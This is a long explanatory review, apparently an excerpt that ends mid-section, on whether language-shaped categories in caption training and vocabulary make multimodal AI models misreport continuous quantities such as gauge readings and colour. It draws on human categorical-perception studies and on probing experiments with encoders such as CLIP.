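# How language-shaped categories distort what multimodal AI systems report about the physical world

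## How a multimodal model turns an image or signal into words

A multimodal AI system takes in something besides text, such as a photograph, a sound recording or a sensor trace, and reports on it in words. The most common kind is the vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text. Pressure, colour, temperature and the size of a shadow on an X-ray all vary continuously, but words sort them into categories that each cover a range of values. Researchers can now partly test whether this makes the reports systematically wrong and, if so, where the errors arise between the image and the answer.

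Suppose a pressure gauge has a scale from 0 to 10 bar, a green zone between 4 and 7, and a needle at 6.8. A VLM that answers "the pressure is normal" is right, but it would also be right at 4.2. That answer is enough for a visitor to the plant. It isn't enough for an engineer who suspects that the pressure is rising towards the red zone and needs to know whether it is 6.3 or 6.8, because "normal" covers both.

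Asking a model for a number changes where the problem arises but doesn't remove it. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025), a benchmark of instrument reading, describes the task as precise local perception plus light arithmetic. The model has to find the needle, work out the interval between ticks, and get the decimal point and the unit right. *Lost in Motion* (2026) uses videos of gauges running at preset speeds and examines whether vision-language models could serve as ready-made measuring instruments. A wrong reading in either test might have nothing to do with vocabulary, and finding out requires knowing how the model turns the image of the needle into a word.

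### From pixels to an answer

The software first resizes the picture to dimensions the model accepts and cuts it into small squares, or patches. One version of OpenAI's widely used CLIP model works on pictures 224 pixels wide and patches 14 pixels wide, which makes 16 rows of 16, or 256 patches. Resizing can remove detail. If the gauge's scale covers 270 degrees, a change of a tenth of a bar turns the needle by 2.7 degrees. When the dial fills the picture and the needle is 100 pixels long, the tip moves by a little under five pixels. When the dial is a quarter as wide, the tip moves by about one pixel, and if resizing blurs out that movement, a richer vocabulary can't recover it.

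The next step is the vision encoder, the part of a VLM that turns an image into lists of numbers, one list per patch (1,024 numbers per list in this CLIP model). The numbers a model uses to encode an input at a given layer are called its representation of that input. The encoder's training determines which physical differences produce different numbers. CLIP learned by matching pictures to captions, so encoding a difference that captions seldom mention did little to improve its score.

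The encoder's lists then pass through a connector, a smaller network that converts them into the language model's format. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) found that this conversion changed 40 to 60% of the representations' nearest neighbours. That alone doesn't prove that information was lost, since a language model might learn to work with the new arrangement. But the paper also measured how much information individual patches lost, and high losses predicted wrong answers. It distinguishes a connector that discards information from one that keeps it but mixes distinct features together.

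The converted lists, now called visual tokens, enter the language model ahead of the question. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out that in most current VLMs each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the model processes the visual tokens the same way whether the question concerns the needle's angle or the colour of the wall. Any processing specific to the question has to happen afterwards, as the model processes the question and composes its answer. Visual detail can therefore reach the language model without influencing the answer. A prior may also override that detail. A prior is the model's expectation before it processes the input, such as that a dog has four legs.

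Finally, the model assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so it must express a continuous quantity as a string of discrete tokens. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, describe language as lossy compression. The word "car" takes up a few bytes, while a photograph of a car takes up a few hundred thousand. Most of the detail lost is detail nobody asked for. They also point out that most multimodal systems turn sound and robot actions into tokens before a language model processes them, so a vibration signal goes through much the same stages as the gauge photograph, but starts with a different encoder.

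### Linear probes

A wrong answer does not show which of these stages lost the detail. The standard tool for finding out is the linear probe, a simple predictor trained on a model's representations to test whether they contain a given piece of information. For the gauge, a researcher would run several hundred photographs with known pressures through the unchanged VLM and record the representation *h* at a chosen layer. The probe is a weighted sum, *w·h + b*, and the researcher fits the weights *w* and the offset *b* so that the sum is close to the true pressure. The researcher then tests the probe on photographs not used in the fitting. If it predicts their pressures accurately, that layer contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

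*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) used probes to test whether a model's representations contain the positions of points on a chart. At every layer, it trained 16 probes on 1,200 images, each to read the coordinates of one object, such as a red square. The 400 test images placed the objects at combinations of coordinates that never occurred in training, so the probes could not succeed by memorising positions. The paper calls a failure "perceptual" if the vision encoder never represented the position, and an "extraction" failure if the encoder represented it but the language model did not retrieve it. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) similarly compares what a small probe can read about a grid's layout from the vision encoder with what the VLM writes in its answer. The probe-report gap is the difference between what a probe can read from a model's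 representations and what the model's written answer gets right.

The gap between what a model encodes and what it reports can be large. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used pictures altered so that the count of something differed from the familiar one, and trained probes (small neural networks, in this case) on every layer of the language model. Among the failures in which the model answered with the familiar number, the probe at some middle layer assigned more than half of the probability to the correct count in 49.8% of cases for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and 62.5% for one with 7 billion. Later layers then shifted to the familiar count, so a sharper camera would have changed little in those cases.

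Probe results can mislead because a flexible enough probe might compute the answer itself from partial information. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) checked for something like this by replacing its linear probes with a more flexible kind. Accuracy rose by at most 0.02, so the information was already accessible to a linear probe. Results also depend on what the researcher probes for. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) attached irrelevant pictures to questions and probed the connector's output in 13 models. The probes recovered the category of the attached picture with a median accuracy of 76.4%, but the category that the question called for only at chance level. This is good evidence that broad categories get through the connector, but it leaves open whether finer details, such as the angle of a needle, do too. A successful probe also doesn't show that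 the model uses the information the probe found.

### Categorical perception in people

The idea that words might influence perception comes from psychology, and began with research on speech. In 1957, Alvin Liberman and colleagues found that listeners tell two sounds apart better when the sounds lie on opposite sides of a boundary between phonemes (the consonants and vowels of a language) than when they lie on the same side, even when the acoustic differences are similar. *Moving away from deficiency models*, a later paper on bilingual listeners, gives an example using voice onset time, the delay before the vocal cords start to vibrate. English /b/ has a delay near 0 milliseconds and /p/ one near 60, with the boundary around 20. Listeners are poor at telling 40 from 60, both of them /p/, but good at telling 10 from 30, though the physical difference is 20 milliseconds each time.

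Categorical perception means telling two stimuli apart better when they fall on opposite sides of a category boundary than when they are equally far apart within one category. It is one kind of category effect, which is any change in how well a person or model tells two inputs apart, or in how it reports them, that depends on whether the two fall under the same word. Speech was the founding case of categorical perception, but it is now in doubt. McMurray (2022), in *The myth of categorical perception*, reviews fifty years of experiments and concludes that the effect in speech is an artefact of task demands, and that listeners encode sound largely continuously and keep its fine detail.

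Colour allows a more direct test of language, because languages divide it differently. Russian speakers have no general word for blue and must choose between *goluboy* (lighter) and *siniy* (darker). In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007) showed Russian and English speakers one blue square above two others and asked which of the lower two matched it exactly. The squares stayed on the screen until the participants answered, so memory played little part. When the shades were close, Russian speakers answered faster if the lower squares fell on different sides of the *siniy/goluboy* boundary (1,164 milliseconds) than if they fell on the same side (1,288 milliseconds). English speakers showed no such advantage.

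As a control, participants silently rehearsed a string of digits in some blocks, which ties up verbal processing, and held a spatial pattern in mind in others. Russian speakers kept their advantage with the spatial pattern (1,162 against 1,270) but lost it with the digits, where the trend was in the opposite direction (1,325 against 1,260). One result that fits less well is that, without interference, Russian speakers were less accurate on close pairs that crossed the boundary (87% against 93%), though according to Winawer and colleagues a trade of accuracy for speed does not account for the main effect.

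Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, repeated the matching task with 40 trials for each pair of shades instead of the original four. They found no speed advantage at the Russian boundary in two experiments, one in Aberdeen and one in Moscow, although Russian speakers did switch from one name to the other more sharply than English speakers switched from "dark blue" to "light blue". Their preferred explanation for the 2007 result is lightness. Darker blues can take longer to tell apart, and the original study averaged dark pairs into its same-side condition. Its Russian participants were also slow overall, which would enlarge any such difference.

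The objection is serious but incomplete, because Martinovic and colleagues did not rerun the interference conditions. Slow responses to dark blues do not by themselves explain why remembering digits would remove the advantage but remembering a spatial pattern would not. The team's first experiment also left out five of the original 20 shades because the monitor could not display them, and its Russian speakers had all learned a second language in early childhood.

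*Categorical color perception shown in a cross-lingual comparison of visual search* (Wakui, Mylonas and colleagues, 2025) tested a colour boundary that English lacks. In Otjihimba, the language of the Himba of Namibia, *serandu* (roughly red) borders directly on *burou* (roughly blue), in a region where English has purple, lilac and pink. Participants looked for the odd-coloured square among twelve and pressed a key to show whether it was on the left or right. The 43 Himba speakers took 803 milliseconds when the odd colour had a different Otjihimba name from the others and 850 when it had the same name. Every pair of colours crossed some English boundary, and British participants took 550 and 566 milliseconds in the same two conditions.

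The 16-millisecond difference among the British suggests that the pairs were not quite equally hard to begin with, so language might explain only the amount by which the Himba difference of 47 milliseconds exceeds it. Himba speakers were also much slower overall, which raises the same worry as with the Russian speakers, but the contrast persisted when Wakui and colleagues compared nine people from each group with similar speeds. The difference was then 36 milliseconds for the Himba and 8 for the British, and the British difference was not statistically significant.

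Winawer and Witthoft (2020), who co-wrote the original study, explain in *Effects of Color Terms on Color Perception and Cognition* why it is hard to show that language causes these effects. Two colours may have different names because they look different, in which case finding that people tell them apart easily shows nothing about the effect of names. Experimenters can avoid this problem by comparing speakers of different languages on the same colours, or by using verbal interference. But Winawer and Witthoft read the interference result as evidence against a change in early perception. If the effect disappears when people can't use labels, then the labels were probably helping with the decision, as a second code alongside the sensory one. Studies comparing speakers of different languages have found no effect of colour terms at the limit of what people can tell apart.

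Wakui and colleagues partly disagree. They mention patients who cannot name colours but still show categorical perception, and suggest that colour words may help to build the categories, which then work without them. Another line of evidence has mostly failed to hold up. Early reports found the colour effect mainly in the right half of the visual field, which feeds the brain's language-dominant side, but Xie and Alanwar list several failed replications, including a set of ten experiments with 230 observers. On balance, there is good evidence that words influence decisions and memory, but only weak evidence that they change what people see. Neither conclusion settles anything about VLMs, which learn from words in quite different ways, although *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* reports that an artificial network separated shades of blue more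 widely after training with Russian colour words than with English ones.

### When an error counts as language-shaped

When the gauge's needle is at 6.8, "in the green zone" is coarse but true, while "in the red zone" is false. Bias is harder to spot because it appears only over many readings. Suppose a model's answers for needles between 6 and 7 bar all drift towards 6.5, so that they are too high at 6.1 and too low at 6.9. Each answer might seem acceptable on its own, but an engineer who relied on them would underestimate every rise in pressure.

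A misreport is a report that is false or omits a distinction the input showed and the task required. So "normal" is a misreport for the engineer but not for the visitor. A faithful report changes when the relevant physical fact changes, and by the right amount. The hard cases involve fine distinctions, which are physical differences that the input shows but ordinary vocabulary does not distinguish.

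Plenty of misreports have nothing to do with words. An error counts as language-shaped if it meets three conditions:

1. The input carried the distinction.
2. The error depends on word boundaries, or on whether the thing is nameable (has a common word or name that the model knows), while the physical difference stays fixed.
3. Changing the vocabulary changes the error.

The first condition applies to the image the model receives after resizing. A probe on the vision encoder can confirm that this image contained the distinction, but a failed probe doesn't show that the distinction was missing, because the encoder itself may have dropped it. Testing the second condition requires pairs of stimuli that are equally far apart physically, some sharing one word and others divided between two. The Russian blues show how easily a difference in lightness can be mistaken for a difference in words.

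The third condition needs the most care because offering the model finer words, asking in another language or requesting a number changes only the question and the answer. If the encoder lost a distinction because its training captions never mentioned it, new words in the prompt will not bring it back. Testing this properly then requires retraining with different captions, which costs far more than changing the prompt.

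Errors that seem to come from language may have other causes. The main ones are low resolution, scarce training data, class imbalance and a bias toward one answer, and each can be checked separately. If enlarging the dial in the image fixes the error, the cause was low resolution. Class imbalance means that one category dominates the training examples. If nine in ten gauges in those examples were normal, "normal" is the safe guess whatever the category is called, and rebalancing the examples should help. A model biased toward one answer, such as "yes" or the first option on a list, keeps giving it when the picture changes, but its answer often changes when the researcher reorders the options. The effect of scarce data is the hardest to separate from that of language, because things without a common name also tend to appear less often in captioned pictures. A fair comparison keeps the number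 and variety of training pictures the same and changes only the names.

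## Does training on captions warp what the vision encoder represents?

Many vision encoders learn from captions before they are connected to a language model, so the encoder is the first place where words could distort a report. If that training taught CLIP to represent every picture captioned "pressure gauge" the same way, the language model might never receive the needle's position.

### How CLIP learns from captions

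Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pictures from the internet and their accompanying text. They first tried training a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned slowly because the text people put next to a picture varies so much. So they used contrastive training instead, which gave CLIP the easier task of matching each picture in a large batch to its caption.

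CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a single list of numbers that summarises the whole picture or caption. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity between image *i* and caption *j*, which is 1 when their embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For a batch of *N* pairs, training minimises

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

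The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption for image *i*, out of all *N* captions. The second is the probability it assigns to the right image for caption *i*. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and let it adjust during training. At that starting value, raising a pair's similarity by 0.07 multiplies its odds by about 2.7. Each of their batches held *N* = 32,768 pairs.

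Two photographs of the same gauge, one reading 6.3 bar and the other 6.8, might both have the caption "pressure gauge on a boiler". They will rarely appear in the same training batch. When they are in different batches, the encoder only has to make each photograph more similar to its own caption than to captions about dogs or kitchens, and the needle's position doesn't help with that.

If the two photographs do land in the same batch, the loss goes up slightly when the needle's position affects their similarity to the caption. The two captions have the same embedding, so neither photograph can give its own caption more than half of the probability. In the other direction, the caption gives the two photographs probabilities *p* and *q*. The loss contains −log *p* − log *q*, and since *p* + *q* can't exceed 1, this is smallest when both are one half. That requires the photographs to be equally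 similar to the caption.

The loss doesn't push the two photographs apart either. It pushes images away from captions that don't match them, but never away from other images, as *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) explains.

### Why the difference can survive

Two photographs can be equally similar to a caption without having the same embedding, just as two points on the same latitude are equally far from the north pole but may lie on opposite sides of the world. Training on millions of captions leaves less room for the embeddings to differ, because they then have to be equally similar to every caption. But the loss applies only to the summary embedding, which CLIP computes from the encoder's internal representation with a final linear projection. VLMs generally use the lists for individual patches instead, and those could still contain the needle's position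 even if the summary embedding doesn't.

In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) analysed a stricter case, where the loss pulls together all images that share a label. For example, the labels might be "dog" and "cat", with some animals of each kind being fluffy. Any solution that minimises this loss gives all the training pictures of dogs the same representation, but the solutions differ on new pictures. A linear classifier can tell fluffy dogs from smooth ones almost perfectly using the representations from some solutions, but does no better than chance using those from the solution with the smallest weights.

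Training tends to end up near the second kind. In one of Xue and colleagues' experiments, the four groups (fluffy dogs, smooth dogs, fluffy cats and smooth cats) were well separated at epoch 45, but the two groups within each class later merged, so the network lost a distinction it had learned. The proofs cover only linear models, although Xue and colleagues also saw the effect in deep networks. CLIP pulls each image towards a caption and not directly towards other images, so the result shows a risk for CLIP but doesn't prove that the same thing happens there.

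The simulations in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) are closer to CLIP because they match two kinds of input. Ten hidden variables generated the "images", and the "captions" left some of them out. After training, the image representations predicted the captioned variables almost perfectly (*R²* near 1) but had lost nearly all information about the omitted ones (*R²* near 0). However, the embedding had exactly as many dimensions as there were captioned variables, so it had no room for anything else. A real encoder has hundreds of dimensions, and experiments would have to show how much room it has left after learning from millions of varied captions.

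### Changing only the captions

To test whether captions are the cause, Schrodi and colleagues trained encoders on the same pictures with different captions. The pictures showed handwritten digits that varied in colour, size, thickness, swelling and fractures. In one experiment, the researchers trained five models, each with captions that always mentioned a different factor and included the others only by chance. They then compared how much sharing each factor increased the similarity between two images. Each model gave the most weight to the factor that its captions always mentioned, whether that was colour, thickness or the digit itself.

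When the captions mentioned more of the attributes, the bias towards the digit shrank and accuracy rose. This is the clearest evidence that captions reshape an encoder, since nothing else changed. It also shows that the bias depends on how likely a caption is to mention something when the picture shows it. Captions of gauges, for example, nearly always say "gauge" but hardly ever give the reading. Overall word frequency doesn't explain the bias, because attribute words are more common than object words in LAION-2B, a large collection of captioned web pictures, and models trained on such data still favour objects.

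According to Schrodi and colleagues, the encoder gives factors that captions seldom mention a smaller scale or fewer dimensions, so that they interfere less with matching images to captions. The encoder would then retain the information but give it less weight. A comparison of 98 off-the-shelf models is consistent with this, at least for ordinary attributes. Models with less bias towards objects were no better at recognising attributes, and models that were good at recognising objects tended to be good at attributes too.

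### Colour categories without captions

Colour is the best-studied continuous quantity that words divide up, and some networks develop colour categories without ever seeing a caption. In *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) took a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 kinds of object. They replaced its last layer and trained only the new one, to sort coloured words into four to nine narrow bands of hue. Then they showed the network hues from between the bands and recorded where its answers switched from one band to the next.

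They repeated this many times, shifting the bands slightly along the spectrum each time. If the network represented hue as an even continuum, the borders should have moved with the bands, but the borders mostly stayed at about seven places. The pattern overlapped by 74% with a simulation of a network that had learned fixed categories, and by 48% with a simulation of one that had none. Ten people who did a similar matching task on a tablet produced borders in much the same places.

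The training task mattered a great deal. The same kind of network, trained on the same photographs to tell natural scenes from man-made ones, did not divide the spectrum the way people do. The result from the object-trained network isn't entirely free of language, because people chose the 1,000 object labels. But the labels were for objects, not colours, and de Vries and colleagues found that the distribution of colours in the photographs might explain some of the borders.

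### How much captions add

*Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception* (Akbarinia, 2025) compared networks of this kind with CLIP. Akbarinia trained a linear classifier on each network's frozen features to pick the odd one out of four images, each showing a coloured shape. The training colours were random, and there was always a right answer. The test used sets with no right answer, in which two images showed the colour being tested and the other two showed typical examples of different categories, such as red and orange. If the classifier picked the red shape, the network had grouped the test colour with orange.

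The test colours were Munsell chips, a standard set of colour samples. For each chip, Akbarinia ran every pair of eight basic colours with 2,904 shapes, a total of 162,624 trials, and compared the results with the names people had given 209 of the chips. Akbarinia also tested CLIP directly with its text encoder, using sentences such as "This is a red shape".

| Source of the categories | Chips placed in the human category |
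|---|---|
| Distance between raw RGB pixel values | 68% |
| Object-recognition networks | up to 76% |
| 24 networks, each trained on a different visual task | 16% to 82% |
| CLIP, vision layers only | up to 89% |
| CLIP with its text encoder | up to 95% |

Akbarinia concludes that vision alone explains most of the human categories (76%, which the abstract rounds to "approximately 80%") and that language explains the rest. The first claim is well supported, but the second depends on which networks one compares. CLIP's vision layers beat the object-recognition networks by 13 points but the best of the 24 task-specific networks by only 7. CLIP also learned from hundreds of times as many pictures as the object-recognition networks, so some of its lead may come from the additional data.

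The 24 networks are the better-controlled comparison because they shared one architecture and one set of pictures. Changing only the training task moved the match by 66 points. Networks trained to find edges in the flat image were near chance, while those trained to find edges in three-dimensional space, or to classify objects, developed human-like categories. The difference of 7 or 13 points for captions is modest by comparison.

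One result suggests a larger role for language. Akbarinia also compared the graded pattern behind each chip's winning category with how consistently British and German adults named the colours. The correlation was 0.63 for CLIP's vision layers and 0.35 for the object-recognition networks, compared with 0.67 between the British and German speakers. Captions may therefore affect the graded structure around a border more than the border's position, but the caveat about different training data applies here too.

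A good match is not yet evidence of categorical perception, and none of these results show that CLIP has trouble telling two blues apart. The test measures which typical colour a chip is closer to, and that can also be worked out from a perfectly smooth colour space, as the 68% for raw pixel values shows.

Gokan and Shapiro (2026), in *Alignment and Refinement*, come closer to testing that. They showed 21 networks pairs of patches that differed only in hue, covering the whole colour circle, and measured how much the responses differed at every layer. In the first layer, networks with and without language training both had categories centred on cyan, magenta and yellow. Language training made the networks more consistent with one another and kept their colour representations steadier from layer to layer. It amplified small distinctions that were also present without it, but created no new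 categories. The abstract doesn't give the size of this effect, so we can't tell from it whether the effect is big enough to matter in a system's report.

### Smooth colour distances

If training on captions made the encoder represent shades of the same colour as more alike, a complete VLM should have trouble telling those shades apart. *Vision Language Models Inherit Human Color Perception* (2026) tested how finely Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct can distinguish colours, in over 68,000 trials. The models had to find the odd colour out, say whether two colours were the same, or match one colour to one of two others. The best predictor of their success was CIEDE2000, a formula that colour scientists built to match the differences people can see, which did better than every measure based on pixel values.

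The CIEDE2000 colour-difference formula stretches some regions of colour space and compresses others, but it has no borders at colour names. When the colours differed only in chromaticity (hue and saturation), the formula accounted for the models' sensitivity so well that the residuals showed no further pattern. A strong category effect should have left one, so this is fairly good evidence against a sharp warp at word boundaries. However, averaging might still hide a small effect at particular borders, and the formula did leave systematic errors when lightness varied.

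The paper also reports probes of Qwen's layers. The patch embeddings, the first step, followed pixel values closely (*R²* of 0.97) and the human formula much less well (0.46), so the human-like structure arises later, either in the rest of the vision encoder or in the language model. The paper attributes this structure to the people who produced the models' training data. It might also come from the pictures themselves, since cameras, screens and file formats are designed for human eyes.

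Results from encoders alone are less clear. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 encoders around 18 reference colours. For each reference, the study sampled 250 colours that people can't tell from it and 250 that they can. It then took the 250 colours whose embeddings were nearest to the reference and measured their overlap with the 250 that look the same to people, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best encoder scored about 0.22, which is hard to interpret because choosing 250 of the 500 at random would score about 0.33. Encoders with language training ranked both at the top and near the bottom, but the ranking may not mean much either.

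Their maps of similarity around each colour don't depend on that score. In the maps for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, similarity fell off smoothly and diffusely, as if small differences in colour had little effect. The maps for DINOv2, which learned from images alone, were sharper. But Ehab and colleagues also describe an earlier comparison of 16 networks by Wickramanayaka and Oizumi, in which only the CLIP models matched people's judgements of similarity among 93 colours in fine detail. An encoder might get the overall arrangement of colours right and still blur small differences between neighbouring colours.

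Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, separate categories from gradation more directly. Their human reference came from a survey of 2,496 people and has 86 categories, in which a colour can belong partly to several categories at once. They showed 330 Munsell chips to eleven encoders and clustered the embeddings. The clusters agreed with the human categories about equally well for all the encoders, with scores of 0.27 to 0.34 for those trained with language and 0.28 to 0.36 for the others.

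The two masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of a picture, kept the gradation best. Their correlation with the graded human pattern was about 0.67, compared with at most 0.58 for the other encoders. In the language-trained encoders, agreement with the human pattern was high in the early layers and fell steadily towards the output, but the same happened in DINOv2, which never saw a caption. This suggests that captions are not the main cause of the loss. A better explanation is that an encoder needs exact colours to rebuild pixels but not to recognise things. Igali and Shamoi suggest something similar, but warn that the encoders also differed in size and training data.

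### The same pictures with and without captions

In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) controlled for data by training two encoders on the same 10 million images. They trained one with CLIP's method and the other with DINO's, which uses no text and learns by comparing altered versions of the same image. Both encoders had the same architecture and were trained for 20 passes through the images. A linear probe on each recognised everyday objects about equally well (65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO).

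The two encoders' results differed on finer categories. CLIP was far better at recognising car models (74.7% against 54.1%) and better at bird species (52.3% against 43.0%), though slightly worse at flowers (78.7% against 80.7%). So caption training can sharpen subtle visual distinctions, probably because people often name car models and bird species in captions. Two saloons with different badges may look much the same to most people, but car adverts caption them with different names, so an encoder trained on those captions can learn to distinguish them.

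Liu and colleagues also report that CLIP had the drawback of being less sensitive than DINO to colour and visual style, but the evidence for this is weaker. They compared pictures that one encoder rated as very similar (above 0.8) and the other as dissimilar (below 0.5). In the examples they show, CLIP seemed to group by object and DINO by colour and style. Their numerical check used repeating patterns such as grids and dots, not colours. The average similarity between different patterns was 0.478 for DINO and 0.497 for CLIP, where lower means better separation. That gap is small, and similarities from two separately trained encoders aren't on a common scale. The gap for letters and digits, which CLIP separated better, was much larger (0.713 against DINO's 0.877).

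When the researchers built a VLM around each encoder, CLIP's version was 7.5 points better at reading text in pictures. With the same language model, the two were within half a point of each other on general questions, reasoning and charts. Whatever sensitivity to colour CLIP lost didn't show up in these scores, but a benchmark average is weak evidence of whether a model can tell two close shades apart.

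In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) compared CLIP, which is trained with captions, and DINOv2, which is trained on images alone. They broke down each model's representations into separate features and looked at the pictures that activated each one. CLIP had a feature for crashes that responded to wrecked cars, plane crashes and cartoon collisions. The closest feature they found in DINOv2 didn't respond reliably to the same pictures. Crashes don't look much alike, so CLIP's grouping probably comes from the word.

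### Lost, or only given less weight

If training on captions only reduces the weight of a distinction, a probe should still find it in the encoder. CLIP is known to mix up which attribute belongs to which object when it matches images with text. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), linear probes on its image embeddings recovered the right pairings with accuracy close to that of a CLIP encoder trained specifically for the task. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) found a similar pattern for object parts. CLIP's own text encoder extracted them poorly from the image representation, while the language model in a VLM could extract them from the same visual features.

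Colour also appears to remain in the encoder in an orderly form. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) rebuilt pictures from the features of SigLIP2, another encoder trained on captions. A single linear transformation of the features swapped red and blue in the rebuilt picture. That would hardly work if the encoder had kept only a colour name for each object.

However, a colour probe can give the right answer without using the colour in the image. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) trained probes on five encoders and could predict an object's usual colour from a greyscale picture. A probe that predicts "yellow" from a photograph of a banana may therefore be relying on the object's identity. Igali and Shamoi also found that, on natural photographs, language-trained encoders were the best at the colour of the main object, and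 their probes were 12 to 14 points more accurate for that object than for the background. The gap was 7 to 11 points for encoders trained on class labels or by DINOv2's method, and close to zero for the masked autoencoders. Captions mention the main object more than the background, so this fits the idea that captions set the weights. But part of the advantage might come from the association between objects and their usual colours.

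Most of the colour category structure in these encoders comes from the visual task and the pictures, and captions strengthen it somewhat. Captions have a larger effect on what an encoder prioritises, making it better at whatever people name and leading it to give less weight to what they leave out. Schrodi and colleagues' retrained models show that the captions are the cause. When researchers looked for the neglected detail in a full-sized encoder, they mostly found it.

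Those cases were colours, attributes and parts of objects, which captions mention at least some of the time. Captions almost never mention a needle's exact angle, so the simulation with *R²* near 0 suggests that an encoder could lose it. Even if the angle isn't lost, giving it little weight in the representation can do harm. If moving the needle from 6.3 to 6.8 changes the representation less than a change in the lighting does, a probe trained on enough examples may still recover the reading, but a language model that has seen few captions about needle positions may never learn to use it.

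## What the language model does with visual detail it has no word for

Vision-language models (VLMs) often answer visual questions worse than their own representations would allow. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) studied VLMs that pair each of four vision encoders with the same language model, and tested each encoder in two ways on six visual tasks. In one test, the VLM answered multiple-choice questions. In the other, the researchers bypassed the language model and worked out the answers from the encoder's representations.

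One task is to match a dot on one photograph, say on an animal's left leg, to whichever of four dots on a second photograph marks the same part. To test the encoder alone, Fu and colleagues compared its numbers for the patch under the reference dot with those for the patch under each candidate, and picked the most similar. With the DINOv2 encoder, this gave the right answer 53.6% of the time. The complete VLM, using the same encoder, was right 22.5% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and 29.8% of the time when the picture was blank. On another task, matching points between two views of one scene, accuracy fell from 81.9% with the encoder alone to 17.0% with the complete VLM.

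The same comparison still worked on the representations inside the connector and in most layers of the language model, so the visual information had reached the language model. Improving the prompt by adding trained prefixes to the question barely helped. Fu and colleagues then trained the encoder, the connector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of parameters each time. On most tasks, training the language model gave the largest improvement.

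The comparison is a little unfair to the VLM. The researchers' method is given the patches to compare, whereas the VLM has to find the dots and read their letters first. Training the language model increased its attention to those patches, so finding them may have been part of the problem. The main experiments also used language models that stayed frozen while the connector learned from pictures, but Fu and colleagues found similar drops in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers trained the parts together.

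Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, found that visual information was lost in both the language model and the vision encoder. In LLaVA-OneVision, the information needed to outline objects built up until about layer 15 of the language model and then fell steeply. In a third of the art-style questions from one benchmark, the language model contained the information needed for the right answer but did not express it. The vision encoder did worse on all six of their tasks after it was trained as part of the vision-language model than before, and on three of them the language model never made up the difference.

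Even so, the language model extracts more information from CLIP's image encoder than CLIP's own text encoder does, and not only about the object parts mentioned earlier. Li, Koh and Du (2025) found that VLMs that generate text were much more accurate than CLIP on many tasks involving fine detail and spatial relations, even though they used the same vision encoder with the same weights. This raises the question of why a language model extracts some kinds of detail and not others.

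### Matching things with and without names

*VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the language model compares things by turning each one into a word and comparing the words. It matches a bicycle pedal in one picture to a pedal in another because it labels both "pedal". When it has no word for something, it improvises a description to compare instead, and that description is often wrong.

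The researchers tested this with the dot-matching task, using photographs from the SPair-71k collection. They sorted the marked points by hand into those with a well-known name, such as a pedal or a seat, and those without, such as the junction between a bicycle's handlebars and its stem. This gave 11,362 questions about nameable points and 11,792 about unnameable ones. The model answered each question twice, first directly with a single letter and then after reasoning step by step. Separately, the researchers matched the language model's representations of a small square around each point and reported the layer where this worked best.

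They also built two versions of the task with tighter controls. One used ten common shapes, such as stars and circles, and "squiggles" made by drawing a smooth curve through random points. The other used the faces of celebrities the model could identify and computer-generated faces of people who don't exist. The results for Qwen3VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, were as follows.

| What the model had to match | Direct answer | Step-by-step answer | Representation matching | Probe-report gap |
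|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nameable points | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% | 3.3 |
| Unnameable points | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% | 13.7 |
| Common shapes | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% | 0.1 |
| Invented shapes | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% | 29.0 |
| Celebrities' faces | 83.9% | 85.2% | 92.8% | 7.6 |
| Unknown faces | 65.7% | 63.8% | 74.1% | 8.4 |

Guessing would give 25%. The gap is the accuracy of representation matching minus that of the better written answer, in percentage points.

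On nameable points, step-by-step reasoning nearly closed the gap between the model's answers and its representations. On unnameable points it helped less, leaving a gap of 13.7 points. The written reasoning of a smaller model, Qwen3VL-2B, suggests why. In one example, it wrote that the reference point and point C were both on an aeroplane's nose cone, so it chose C. In another, it described two candidate points on a car as "the top of the rear window", although one was at the bottom, and it chose the bottom one.

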